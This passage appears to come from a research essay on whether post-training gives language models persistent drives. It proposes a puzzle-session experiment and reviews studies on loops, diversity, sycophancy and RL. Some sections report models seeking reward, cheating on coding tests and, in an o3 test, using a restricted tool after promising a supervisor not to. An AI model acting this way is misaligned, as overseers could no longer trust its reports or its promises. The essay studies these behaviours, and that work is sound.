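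Getting the same result on every run doesn't rule out a loop either. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. For each model, they then divided the squared distance between its final replies and the nearest other model's by the spread of its own final replies, also measured as a squared distance. The ratio was above 1 for every model (1.5 to 4.1), so each model had its own region where debates tended to end. The regions remained when they gave the copies neutral roles, and when they repeated some debates with three random seeds.

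This shows that finished models have stable conversational habits, though a conversation that repeated itself exactly would also end in the same region every time. Ko and Geiping mention earlier work in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own text settled into a two-step cycle, explained there as next-token prediction reinforcing itself. Subtracting the topic average also removes much of what the copies were talking about, so the regions probably reflect style more than any choice of activity.

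For the puzzle session, the following rule would separate most loops from continued activity.

1. Compare each message with all of the model's earlier messages in the session. Mark it as repeated if more than half of its ten-word sequences have appeared before, or if its puzzle has an answer the model already used.
2. Treat the session as locked from the first of two repeated messages in a row, and count only the new puzzles before that point.
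3. Have a coder who doesn't know the checkpoint note what each remaining message adds. Three messages in a row that add nothing also lock the session, which catches loops like the changing goodbyes.
4. Restart each locked session from just before the lock, once at a higher temperature and once after an unrelated question from the user. See whether the model writes new puzzles, repeats itself again or does something else.
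5. Report the share of locked sessions for every checkpoint, alongside the count of new puzzles.

The thresholds are starting points that the experimenter can adjust using the ten requested puzzles, because a good filter should flag almost none of those. The experimenter must remove fixed phrases such as "Unscramble these letters" before the comparison, or every puzzle will look repeated. They should also vary the wording of the user's replies, because thirty identical messages saying "It's up to you" make the transcript more repetitive regardless of what the model writes.

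The rule can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an SFT checkpoint writes six new puzzles and then repeats the last one until turn 30, while a DPO checkpoint writes 12 new puzzles and says goodbye. Counting every turn with a puzzle gives 30 against 12, which would suggest that preference training weakened an interest in puzzles. Under the rule, the counts are 6 and 12. The SFT figure is only a minimum, because the model might have written more new puzzles if it hadn't started repeating itself.

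Discarding every locked session would leave no sessions at SFT step 6000. At other checkpoints, the sessions that don't lock might be unusual in other ways.

If a restarted model leaves the loop and says goodbye, the loop probably caused its apparent persistence. If it goes back to writing new puzzles, there is some persistence to explain, and the experimenter can repeat the session with recipes instead of puzzles.

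### Narrower answers

A model can avoid loops within a session and still do nearly the same thing in every session. In a study published in April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues measured repetition across sessions in 13 of the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, math, code, stories and contested questions of value. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt.

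On average, the Think branch lost 62% of Base's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% during RL. The Instruct branch lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RL. All percentages are shares of Base's diversity. Instruct starts from the Think model after its SFT stage, so the changes are easier to follow in training order.

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Share of Base's diversity |
|---|---|---|
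| Base | Scratch | 100% |
| Think-SFT | Base | 38% |
| Think-DPO | Think-SFT | 34% |
| Think, after RL | Think-DPO | 38% |
| Instruct-SFT | Think-SFT | 62% |
| Instruct-DPO | Instruct-SFT | 39% |
| Instruct, after RL | Instruct-DPO | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of its versions | Base | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety. SFT restored some of that variety, which reduced the loss to the 38% listed.

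The answers lost variety in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the difference in meaning among the Think model's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that Base wrote about 6.9 truly different stories out of 16, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to Base's more than 97% of the time, but those stories kept to a few formulas.

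Some diversity is lost only because the model makes fewer mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained on one set of coding problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In the puzzle session, a base model's broken anagrams would also add variety that has little to do with interests, so the experimenter should compare only well-formed puzzles.

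Narrower output can easily look like a stable preference. Suppose a base model writes a puzzle in 40% of free-choice periods, writes a recipe in 35% and stops in 25%. This slight lean toward puzzles might just reflect how common the activities are in its training text. Now suppose that post-training makes every likely choice more likely, without favoring any particular activity. A simple way to model this is to raise each probability to a power $k$ and rescale:

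$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}}$$

With $k = 10$, the model writes a puzzle 79% of the time and a recipe 21% of the time, and stops in fewer than 1% of sessions. It now seems to have a clear and reliable preference for puzzles, although training added nothing specific to puzzles.

The same formula suggests a check. For any two activities,

$$\ln\frac{p_a'}{p_b'} = k\,\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

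so general narrowing multiplies every log-odds by the same $k$. The experimenter can estimate $k$ from activities other than puzzles, such as recipes, riddles and short poems, and use it to predict the odds of puzzles against recipes. In the example, those odds should rise from 8 to 7 to about 3.8 to 1. If the post-trained model's odds are 20 to 1, general narrowing explains only part of the change.

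The assumption that training raises every probability to the same power is a baseline, not a full account of training. If it were fully accurate, a higher sampling temperature could restore the variety that training removes, but Karouzos and colleagues cite work finding that it can't. Checking a model against this baseline also takes many sessions, because the odds of an activity are hard to estimate when the model rarely chooses it.

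The training data seems to matter as much as the method. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but DPO removed only 4% of Base's diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the state of the model when DPO began. Two related models had written all the SFT answers for Think, and imitating them left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, which probably helped the model regain some variety. In RL-Zero, the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of Base's diversity, while the versions rewarded for working code kept 88%.

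The researchers leave to future work the experiment of changing only the data while holding everything else fixed. Retraining a model whose outputs have narrowed may restore some variety whatever the new data contains. Still, the results rule out a general claim such as "SFT makes models repetitive". Similarly, if SFT increases persistence with puzzles in one model family, it could reduce it in another.

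DPO made Olmo's text more varied in the self-conversations, but it made the answers less varied in the study by Karouzos and colleagues. These results are compatible because the transcripts show whether a conversation moves on from one turn to the next, while Karouzos and colleagues compared separate answers to one prompt. After DPO, a model could tell a story with an advancing plot and still tell roughly the same story every time. The two experiments also used models of different sizes. A persistence study should report both kinds of variety.

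### Creating a tendency and amplifying one

When a behavior becomes more common after a training stage, the stage may have created the tendency or strengthened an existing one. If the base model already tended to choose puzzles and preference training strengthened that tendency, it came from text prediction. Sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user, is a good example because researchers have studied it both across training stages and inside the network. It bears on drives only by analogy, since it isn't a form of persistence.

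In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Try again." The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through RL.

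The preference data contained almost nothing that resembled this behavior. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in. The preferred answers didn't agree with users more than the rejected ones did.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the winning answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the losing one. In the same test, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. If model $C$ writes all the winners and model $R$ all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels in DPO is

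$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer $y$. Anything more typical of the larger model gets a higher reward, including habits that hardly show in any one answer. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different writers and found that the log-ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

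The researchers also tested the explanation by swapping the labels. Training on the original Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while exchanging the winners and losers gave 0.6%. SFT on the winning answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which means much of the increase came from comparing the two models' answers. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers substituted answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled there too.

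Persistence might spread in the same way. If the larger model tends to keep writing puzzles after the user has finished, a model trained on these pairs could learn to do the same, even from answers about an unrelated topic such as tax law. Searching the training data for puzzles wouldn't reveal the cause, and removing suspicious examples might not help. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, with little effect. A better test would be to measure how long the two models that wrote the answers persist with puzzles, then swap the labels and retrain.

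The SFT checkpoint already gave in 12% of the time, so DPO amplified an existing tendency in Olmo. The study didn't test the base model, so SFT might have created that tendency. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that post-training strengthened the attention heads that carry a stated opinion in Llama 3.1 8B, and it also provides some evidence about where those heads came from. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran each question with and without a wrong answer stated in the prompt. They then copied one head's output from the clean run into the misled run and measured how far the model moved back toward its original answer.

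Seven of the ten heads that most strongly carried the stated answer in the instruction-tuned model were also in the base model's top ten, so most of these heads were in place before post-training. The tuned model's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that a single head completely restores the original answer. The same ten heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model.

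The two studies measured different kinds of sycophancy, so together they don't show that text prediction creates sycophancy and DPO amplifies it. In Blank and colleagues' main test, users objected without naming another answer. In Llama, responses to such vague objections relied on a largely different set of heads, with only four of the top ten in common, and the researchers did not look for those heads in the base model. The base model's prompt also stated "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to a user. Heads that carry such a statement help predict ordinary text, and in the base model they may have had nothing to do with pleasing anyone.

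Training can also make an existing habit show up more often without strengthening it. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a small version of SFT on the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B, using about 25,000 examples and updating only a small set of added weights. To prevent habits such as presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid, they removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible, but this generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Separately, they deleted the bold markers from all the training examples, and the model used bold text just as often. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits.

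The methods for finding responsible examples can work. When the researchers mixed harmful financial advice into ordinary data, the best method found 97% of the advice, and removing what it found eliminated the bad behavior. Rosser and Lee suspect that the mid-trained model already contained an assistant character with most of these habits, and that SFT mainly made the model adopt it more consistently. In their tests, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their SFT.

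That difference alone could produce a large apparent change in persistence. Suppose both versions write another puzzle in 40% of the sessions where they give a usable answer in the free-choice period. The mid-trained model would then write extra puzzles in 5.8% of all sessions and the SFT model in 19.6%, more than three times as often, even though both are equally likely to write one once they are acting as an assistant. The experimenter can correct for this by comparing only usable sessions and by starting every reply with the same neutral word. When Rosser and Lee made similar corrections, the mid-trained model moved closer to the SFT model on every habit, and for some habits the gap disappeared.

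Refusing harmful requests was the clearest exception. It did not become more common when the mid-trained model's reply began with "Okay," or when SFT used only coding problems, and it came back when the researchers added the examples their methods had linked to refusal. Their experiment was small, and full-scale SFT could teach more habits from scratch. Still, like refusal, a puzzle-writing tendency created by SFT should be missing from the earlier checkpoint under every reasonable prompt and should depend on particular training examples.

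## What reinforcement learning could add

Habits learned through SFT have to come from the example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has no answers to copy, so it can pick up a habit that nobody demonstrated if attempts with that habit tend to score better. This could make a model more persistent, but we couldn't tell from a longer puzzle session exactly what the model had learned.

### Learning from a score

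One common RL method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the scores to tell attempts at the same task apart, as *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a personal blog post, explains. It repeats these steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. The scorer gives each attempt a score $r_i$.
3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average score $\bar r$, usually divided by the spread of the scores $s$:

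$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

4. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of the others less likely.

Suppose the task is to write a function, and two of eight attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. In both passing attempts, the model ran its code, got an error and tried again. In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training reinforces the original mistake along with the retry. Over many tasks, the mistakes also appear in failing attempts, which cancels their credit, while retrying keeps appearing in successful ones. SFT would teach retrying only if the example answers included failed first tries.

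*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under selection. In a simplified form, if a share $p$ of attempts has some trait, one small update changes that share by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the two averages are the advantages of attempts with and without the trait. The study trained a toy model whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. A trait that went along with quality became more common although the reward never mentioned it, and a trait that went along with low quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change at all.

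Suppose a model checks its work in 30% of attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. If that gap stays constant and the formula uses raw scores, the log-odds of checking rise by 0.2 per unit of training, and after ten units the model checks 76% of the time. Math, code and search tasks could all reinforce checking, so the habit may become strong even if checking helps only a little in each.

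Training doesn't always reward effort, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared several ways of scoring a search agent's answers. When partly correct answers earned partial credit, the agent made fewer tool calls and wrote shorter responses as its reward rose. When only an exact match counted, tool calls and response length both stayed high. Perhaps partial credit makes a quick, nearly correct answer good enough. In *SciLENS* (2026), a research agent started at about 48 tool calls per task. Over 1,200 training steps, that number fell early, then rose, then fell again, while the agent's reward rose and leveled off. Comparing only the starting and final checkpoints would miss the increase in the middle. The Olmo copies that wrote sparse "zen" messages late in RL are another reason not to assume that more RL means more activity.

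RL can also strengthen a habit that has no effect on the score. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two equally rewarded ways of doing a task, such as completing some code while happy or while distressed. Whichever way the model uses more often at first can become more dominant, because it appears in more of the successful attempts and is reinforced more. The simplified formula above omits this effect. A slight habit of adding one more puzzle could grow in the same way, even if it never raised the score.

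### Long effort, a taste for rewarded tasks, and reward-seeking

RL could add at least three things that would look like persistence in the puzzle session. One is a general habit of long effort, in which the model continues, checks and retries whatever it is doing. Under the definitions used here, that habit is a trained default.

RL could also add a taste for the kind of task that earned reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that rewarding a behavior improves the skill and reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on, and that both effects then spread to similar tasks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* mostly uses "motivation" to mean high-level features inside the model that sit between the input and the choice of tokens. Word puzzles resemble the tasks in RL with verifiable rewards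 because a program can check whether an anagram uses the right letters, whereas it can't check whether a soup tastes good. This taste could count as a drive if it passed the earlier tests, though it might be a drive toward checkable tasks in general rather than word puzzles in particular.

The remaining possibility is reward-seeking, in which the model represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig some unit tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward even though it behaves as intended. A reward-seeking model that writes puzzles has no particular attachment to them and would write recipes if it thought recipes scored better.

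| What RL added | After ten recipes | If sums are also on offer | If the model believes graders reward stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long effort | Writes more recipes | Stays with whatever it was doing | Continues |
| A taste for checkable tasks | Often switches to puzzles | Chooses sums about as often as puzzles | Continues |
| Reward-seeking | Does what it expects to score well | Does what it expects to score well | Stops |

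An experimenter who compares puzzles only with recipes would therefore mistake a preference for checkable tasks for a drive toward puzzles. The comparison also needs an activity that is checkable but isn't a word puzzle, such as sums. The predictions for reward-seeking are also less definite than they look, because Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that RL could just as plausibly produce several similar motives that aren't aimed at reward in particular.

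### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model driven to help the user and a model driven to get a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helping. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs in which the grader and the user disagree.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used checkpoints from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained both to predict the text of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of Python, such as building lists with comprehensions, while users prefer for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the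 same coding tasks, and the measure of reward-seeking was

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy uses the style $f$. The terms in brackets give the copy's beliefs, so $G_f, D_{\neg f}$ means the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers the alternative. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models respond, because the copies could otherwise imitate those models.

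The reversal matters because results from a single belief would be ambiguous. A model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please the user. Højmark and colleagues saw models make this kind of inference in early trials. The documents might also make a model more likely to write comprehensions just by mentioning them. Neither explanation accounts for a consistent gap in the grader's favor when both copies read about both styles and only the preferences are swapped.

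Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and the other parties tended to widen from early to late checkpoints. The researchers also set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against each other, and the gaps between these changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to every authority the documents described.

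The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

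| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

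Counting visible signs would have shown much less. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

Counting turns in the puzzle session has the same weakness. Suppose two checkpoints each write another puzzle in 55% of ordinary sessions. The experimenter trains some copies of each to believe that graders reward carrying on after the user has finished and that users dislike it, and trains other copies to believe the reverse. The first checkpoint's copies persist in 60% of sessions under the first belief and 50% under the second, while the second checkpoint's copies persist in 95% and 15%. Despite the identical ordinary counts,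 most of the second checkpoint's persistence depends on its beliefs about what graders reward. The first checkpoint's persistence needs another explanation, which could be long effort, a taste for the task or one of the older habits.

To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please. The measure also responded to models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. On the comprehension feature, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

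All of this evidence comes from assigned tasks, mostly in coding, and the earliest checkpoint was already partway through RL. In a free-choice period, a model may not think it is being graded, and then it is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do. The method may also get harder to use. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might notice that the documents are false.

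The result may not hold for other RL runs either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL stage was probably much smaller than o3's, which could explain the difference, or the documents may have worked less well on Olmo. It would be a mistake to assume that Olmo, the model family best suited to stage comparison, has become reward-seeking just because o3 did.

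### Varied training

The variety of the RL tasks may affect which of the three products appears. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Like the Price equation, it treats a change in a model's behavior as the result of selection. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

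A simplified calculation, separate from the framework's own equations, shows why. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of training equally among $N$ kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gains 0.4 in log-odds per unit spent there, or $40/N$ in total. Reward-seeking gains only 0.1 per unit, but it gains on every task, for a total of 10. If reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick, its log-odds start $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$ lower, so it becomes more common than the trick only if the trick gains less than about 3.09. The trick gains 3.33 with 12 kinds of task and 3.08 with 13, so reward-seeking becomes more common at 13.

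An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A reader of *Physics of RL* suggested that this requires reward-seeking to transfer between tasks more easily than the model can learn each local skill. If so, the outcome also depends on how hard the tasks are.

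The habits of checking and retrying transfer between tasks, so varied training should also favor long effort. Training on other tasks does little to strengthen a preference for one kind of task, so such a preference seems more likely after narrow RL. Researchers could test this with Olmo's RL-Zero versions. After the same number of training steps, the code version should prefer code more strongly than the mixed version does. Nobody appears to have run this test in a free-choice period.

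### Plotting persistence against RL steps

Released checkpoints from within an RL run let researchers see when a behavior changes. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* did this for a model's remarks that it might be in a test. These remarks were almost absent during pretraining, at about 1%, became much more common with SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RL. The post also cites a comparison of two finished 32B Think models, one of which had about three more weeks of RL and made such remarks roughly twice as often. This comparison is a cleaner test of RL than most because the two models' training was otherwise identical.

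The Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code releases are the most useful for studying persistence. In *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, the Allen Institute for AI describes the RL-Zero family as experimental models for studying RL with verifiable rewards. The code model's checkpoints are public, and Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) have already used them in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* to study how models keep track of which item belongs to which name.

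An experimenter could run the plain-transcript version of the puzzle session on Base and on ten of these checkpoints, then plot how often a new puzzle follows ten puzzles and a new recipe follows ten recipes. If the two curves rise together, RL has probably strengthened effort in general. Since this branch earned reward only for code, the puzzle curve could rise faster than the recipe curve only because puzzles resemble coding in some way. A third curve for small programming exercises would help, because a preference for rewarded tasks should appear there earliest and most strongly. Testing for reward-seeking takes more work, since every checkpoint needs a pair of copies with opposite beliefs.

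With 100 sessions per checkpoint and a persistence rate near 50%, two checkpoints have to differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference stands out from chance. With 400 sessions per checkpoint, about 7 points is enough. The training logs would also help, because if persistence rises and falls with the length of the model's coding attempts, it is probably a side effect of that length.

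A branch without SFT or DPO rules out several rival explanations. The model can't have learned to offer help from SFT answers, to write at length from raters' preferences, or to persist from the models that wrote the preference pairs. It still inherits the effects of any instruction data Base saw in mid-training. The branch can't show how RL affects a model that has already had SFT. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared agents that had different supervised training before the same RL. Their rewards followed the same curve and ended at the same level, but from about step 20 one agent's choices stayed more varied than the other's. The experimenter should therefore also compare Olmo's Instruct-DPO checkpoint with the finished Instruct model, and have more confidence in a change that appears in both comparisons.

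One branch is also only one run of a training process that involves a lot of chance. Zhong (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, 2026) trained the same small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. Every run ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one posed as a Party loyalist, and another awarded its own draft "a full Band 10/10". Training with a program that checks code allows far less variation than letting a model grade itself. But the program doesn't check what the model does in its free time, so that behavior may vary between runs more than coding skill does.

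### Whether RL only sharpens the base model

A skeptic could object that RL adds nothing, because it only makes the base model's existing behaviors more frequent. The toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking* partly supports this, since a trait that never appears in any attempt can't spread. *Shaping the exploration* likewise points out that the reward function evaluates only what the model tries. On this view, an RL-trained model that persists with puzzles shows a tendency the base model already had.

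This objection is serious for questions about what a model can do. But a drive is a disposition, which depends partly on how often the model does something. Small changes in frequency also compound over a long session. A model that continues with probability 0.5 at each turn completes ten more turns in about one in 1,000 sessions. If RL raises that probability to 0.95, the model completes them in 60% of sessions. Each step was already common in the base model, but the experimenter would almost never have seen the whole sequence. Once long sequences are common, RL can also reward behavior that occurs only near their end, which the base model rarely reached.

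The objection is useful for interpreting a rise in persistence, because RL may only have strengthened all of Base's preferences at once. The log-odds check for general narrowing applies here too, although narrowing is less of a worry in RL-Zero. An experimenter with enough computing power could also train another branch from Base with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about the tasks, so if persistence grows just as much in that branch, the rewards for working code didn't cause it.

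## Calculating what remains once the habits are removed

Even with every control in place, the experimenter has several rates of persistence and needs to calculate one figure for the part specific to puzzles. The calculation uses four groups of sessions, two for each model. The base model and the RL-trained model each have a free-choice period after ten word puzzles in one group and after ten recipes, the comparison activity, in the other.

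The outcome is the share of sessions still on the activity at the tenth free turn. A puzzle session counts if the model's tenth free message contains a new puzzle and the model hasn't stopped or switched activities before then. The same rule applies to recipe sessions. Sessions of either kind don't count if they have locked into a loop. Small differences in the chance of continuing compound over ten turns. A 0.942 chance at each turn gives a share of 55%, while 0.925 gives 46%.

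### The residual formula

Write $p$ for the share in each group. The residual is

$$R = \big(p_{\text{RL, puzzles}} - p_{\text{RL, recipes}}\big) - \big(p_{\text{base, puzzles}} - p_{\text{base, recipes}}\big)$$

with the habits suppressed in the same way in all four groups. The first bracket shows how much more the trained model persists with puzzles than with recipes. The second subtracts any such difference that the base model already had, perhaps because lists of puzzles tend to run longer than lists of recipes in ordinary text.

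*Represented but misread* used the same form of calculation for a different purpose. It measured how much 16 labeled examples improved text classification in the base and post-trained versions of a model, then reported the difference between the two gains with a confidence interval.

The formula works only if the four groups share a format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran base and post-trained models on the same software problems but with different supporting software, so it calls the comparison descriptive rather than an estimate of post-training's effect.

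Subtracting the base model's gap can hide a tendency that the trained model still has. If both models persist with puzzles 30 points more often than with recipes, $R$ is zero, although the trained model clearly favors puzzles. The residual measures only what training added, but a tendency that predates post-training could still be a drive. The experimenter should therefore report the first bracket alongside $R$.

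### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Base, puzzles | Base, recipes | RL-trained, puzzles | RL-trained, recipes | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits free | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Offers barred, length capped, no user | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

When habits are free to operate, persistence with puzzles rises by 0.38 from the base model to the RL-trained model. Persistence with recipes rises by 0.22 over the same training, so 0.22 of the increase for puzzles is general persistence and the remaining 0.16 is specific to puzzles.

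Some of that 0.16 could still come from habits, for instance if the model offers another puzzle more readily than another recipe. In the second row, the experimenter has barred offers, capped the length of each message and removed the user. The puzzle rate then rises by only 0.14 and the recipe rate by 0.06, which leaves a residual of 0.08. About a fifth of the original increase remains after both subtractions.

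### How many sessions it takes

A residual of 0.08 could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent observations. The variances of independent groups add up, so the standard error of the residual is

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum covers the four groups and $n$ is the number of sessions in each. For the second row of the table, the sum is 0.978. With 200 sessions per group, the standard error is about 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.22. The data are compatible with no preference, and also with one more than twice as large as the estimate. As *Interaction effect* warns, a failure to detect a difference is no evidence that there is none.

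The drop in the residual from 0.16 with habits free to 0.08 with them removed has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could be chance. The first residual is significant (its interval, 0.03 to 0.29, excludes zero) and the second is not, but that doesn't show that the habits explain the residual. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers made this mistake. Oxytocin had a significant effect in a game of trust (p = 0.04) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98), and the researchers concluded that it specifically affects trust, without testing the difference between the games.

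With about 590 sessions per group, the lower end of the interval around 0.08 would just touch zero. That still isn't enough to plan on, because the estimate will come out below the true value about half the time. To detect a true residual of 0.08 in 80% of experiments, Miller's approach to sample size gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{R^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.978}{0.0064} \approx 1{,}200$$

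per group, or 4,800 sessions altogether. Halving the residual would quadruple the number.

These figures assume independent sessions. If 1,200 sessions start from 30 scripted openings, the sessions that share an opening will resemble each other, and the true uncertainty will be larger. Miller found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3 on three common benchmarks. With a threefold increase, the experimenter would need nine times as many sessions for the same precision. It's better to write many openings and give the same ones to both models, so that an unusually tempting set of puzzles affects both.

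Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the behavior under study. For a single choice between continuing and stopping, a model that continues 55% of the time would always continue at temperature zero, and one that continues 46% of the time would never continue, which would widen the gap between them from nine percentage points to 100.

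More sessions also can't show whether another RL run would have produced the same model. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran RL three times with each of two reward objectives and measured how strongly the models' actions depended on their stated reasoning. The three runs that rewarded accuracy scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. The runs differed from each other by more than the two objectives did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models from the same recipe with different random seeds and found the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

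Nobody knows how much the residual would vary between runs. If its standard deviation were 0.05, a single RL run with 1,200 sessions per group would estimate RL's effect with a standard error of about 0.058, and a residual of 0.08 would again be indistinguishable from zero. Spreading the same number of trained-model sessions over five runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.036.

Results vary less between runs for some kinds of training. When Højmark and colleagues repeated their false-belief training in one setting, the results agreed closely, although any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. A claim about RL in general needs several runs, while one is enough for a claim about a single released model.

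### Percentage points and log-odds

Training can also change the difference between two percentages even when it multiplies the odds of both by the same factor. Suppose a base model persists with puzzles in 10% of sessions and with recipes in 5%, and training multiplies both odds by nine. The rates become 50% and 32%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 18, giving a residual of 0.13. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this a mechanical interaction. It happens because an equal change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%.

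Neither scale is the correct one. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that differences in probability test whether effects add, whereas logistic regression tests whether they multiply. An experimenter can report both and be more confident if they agree. They agree in the invented example, where the suppressed residual is 0.32 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.29, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

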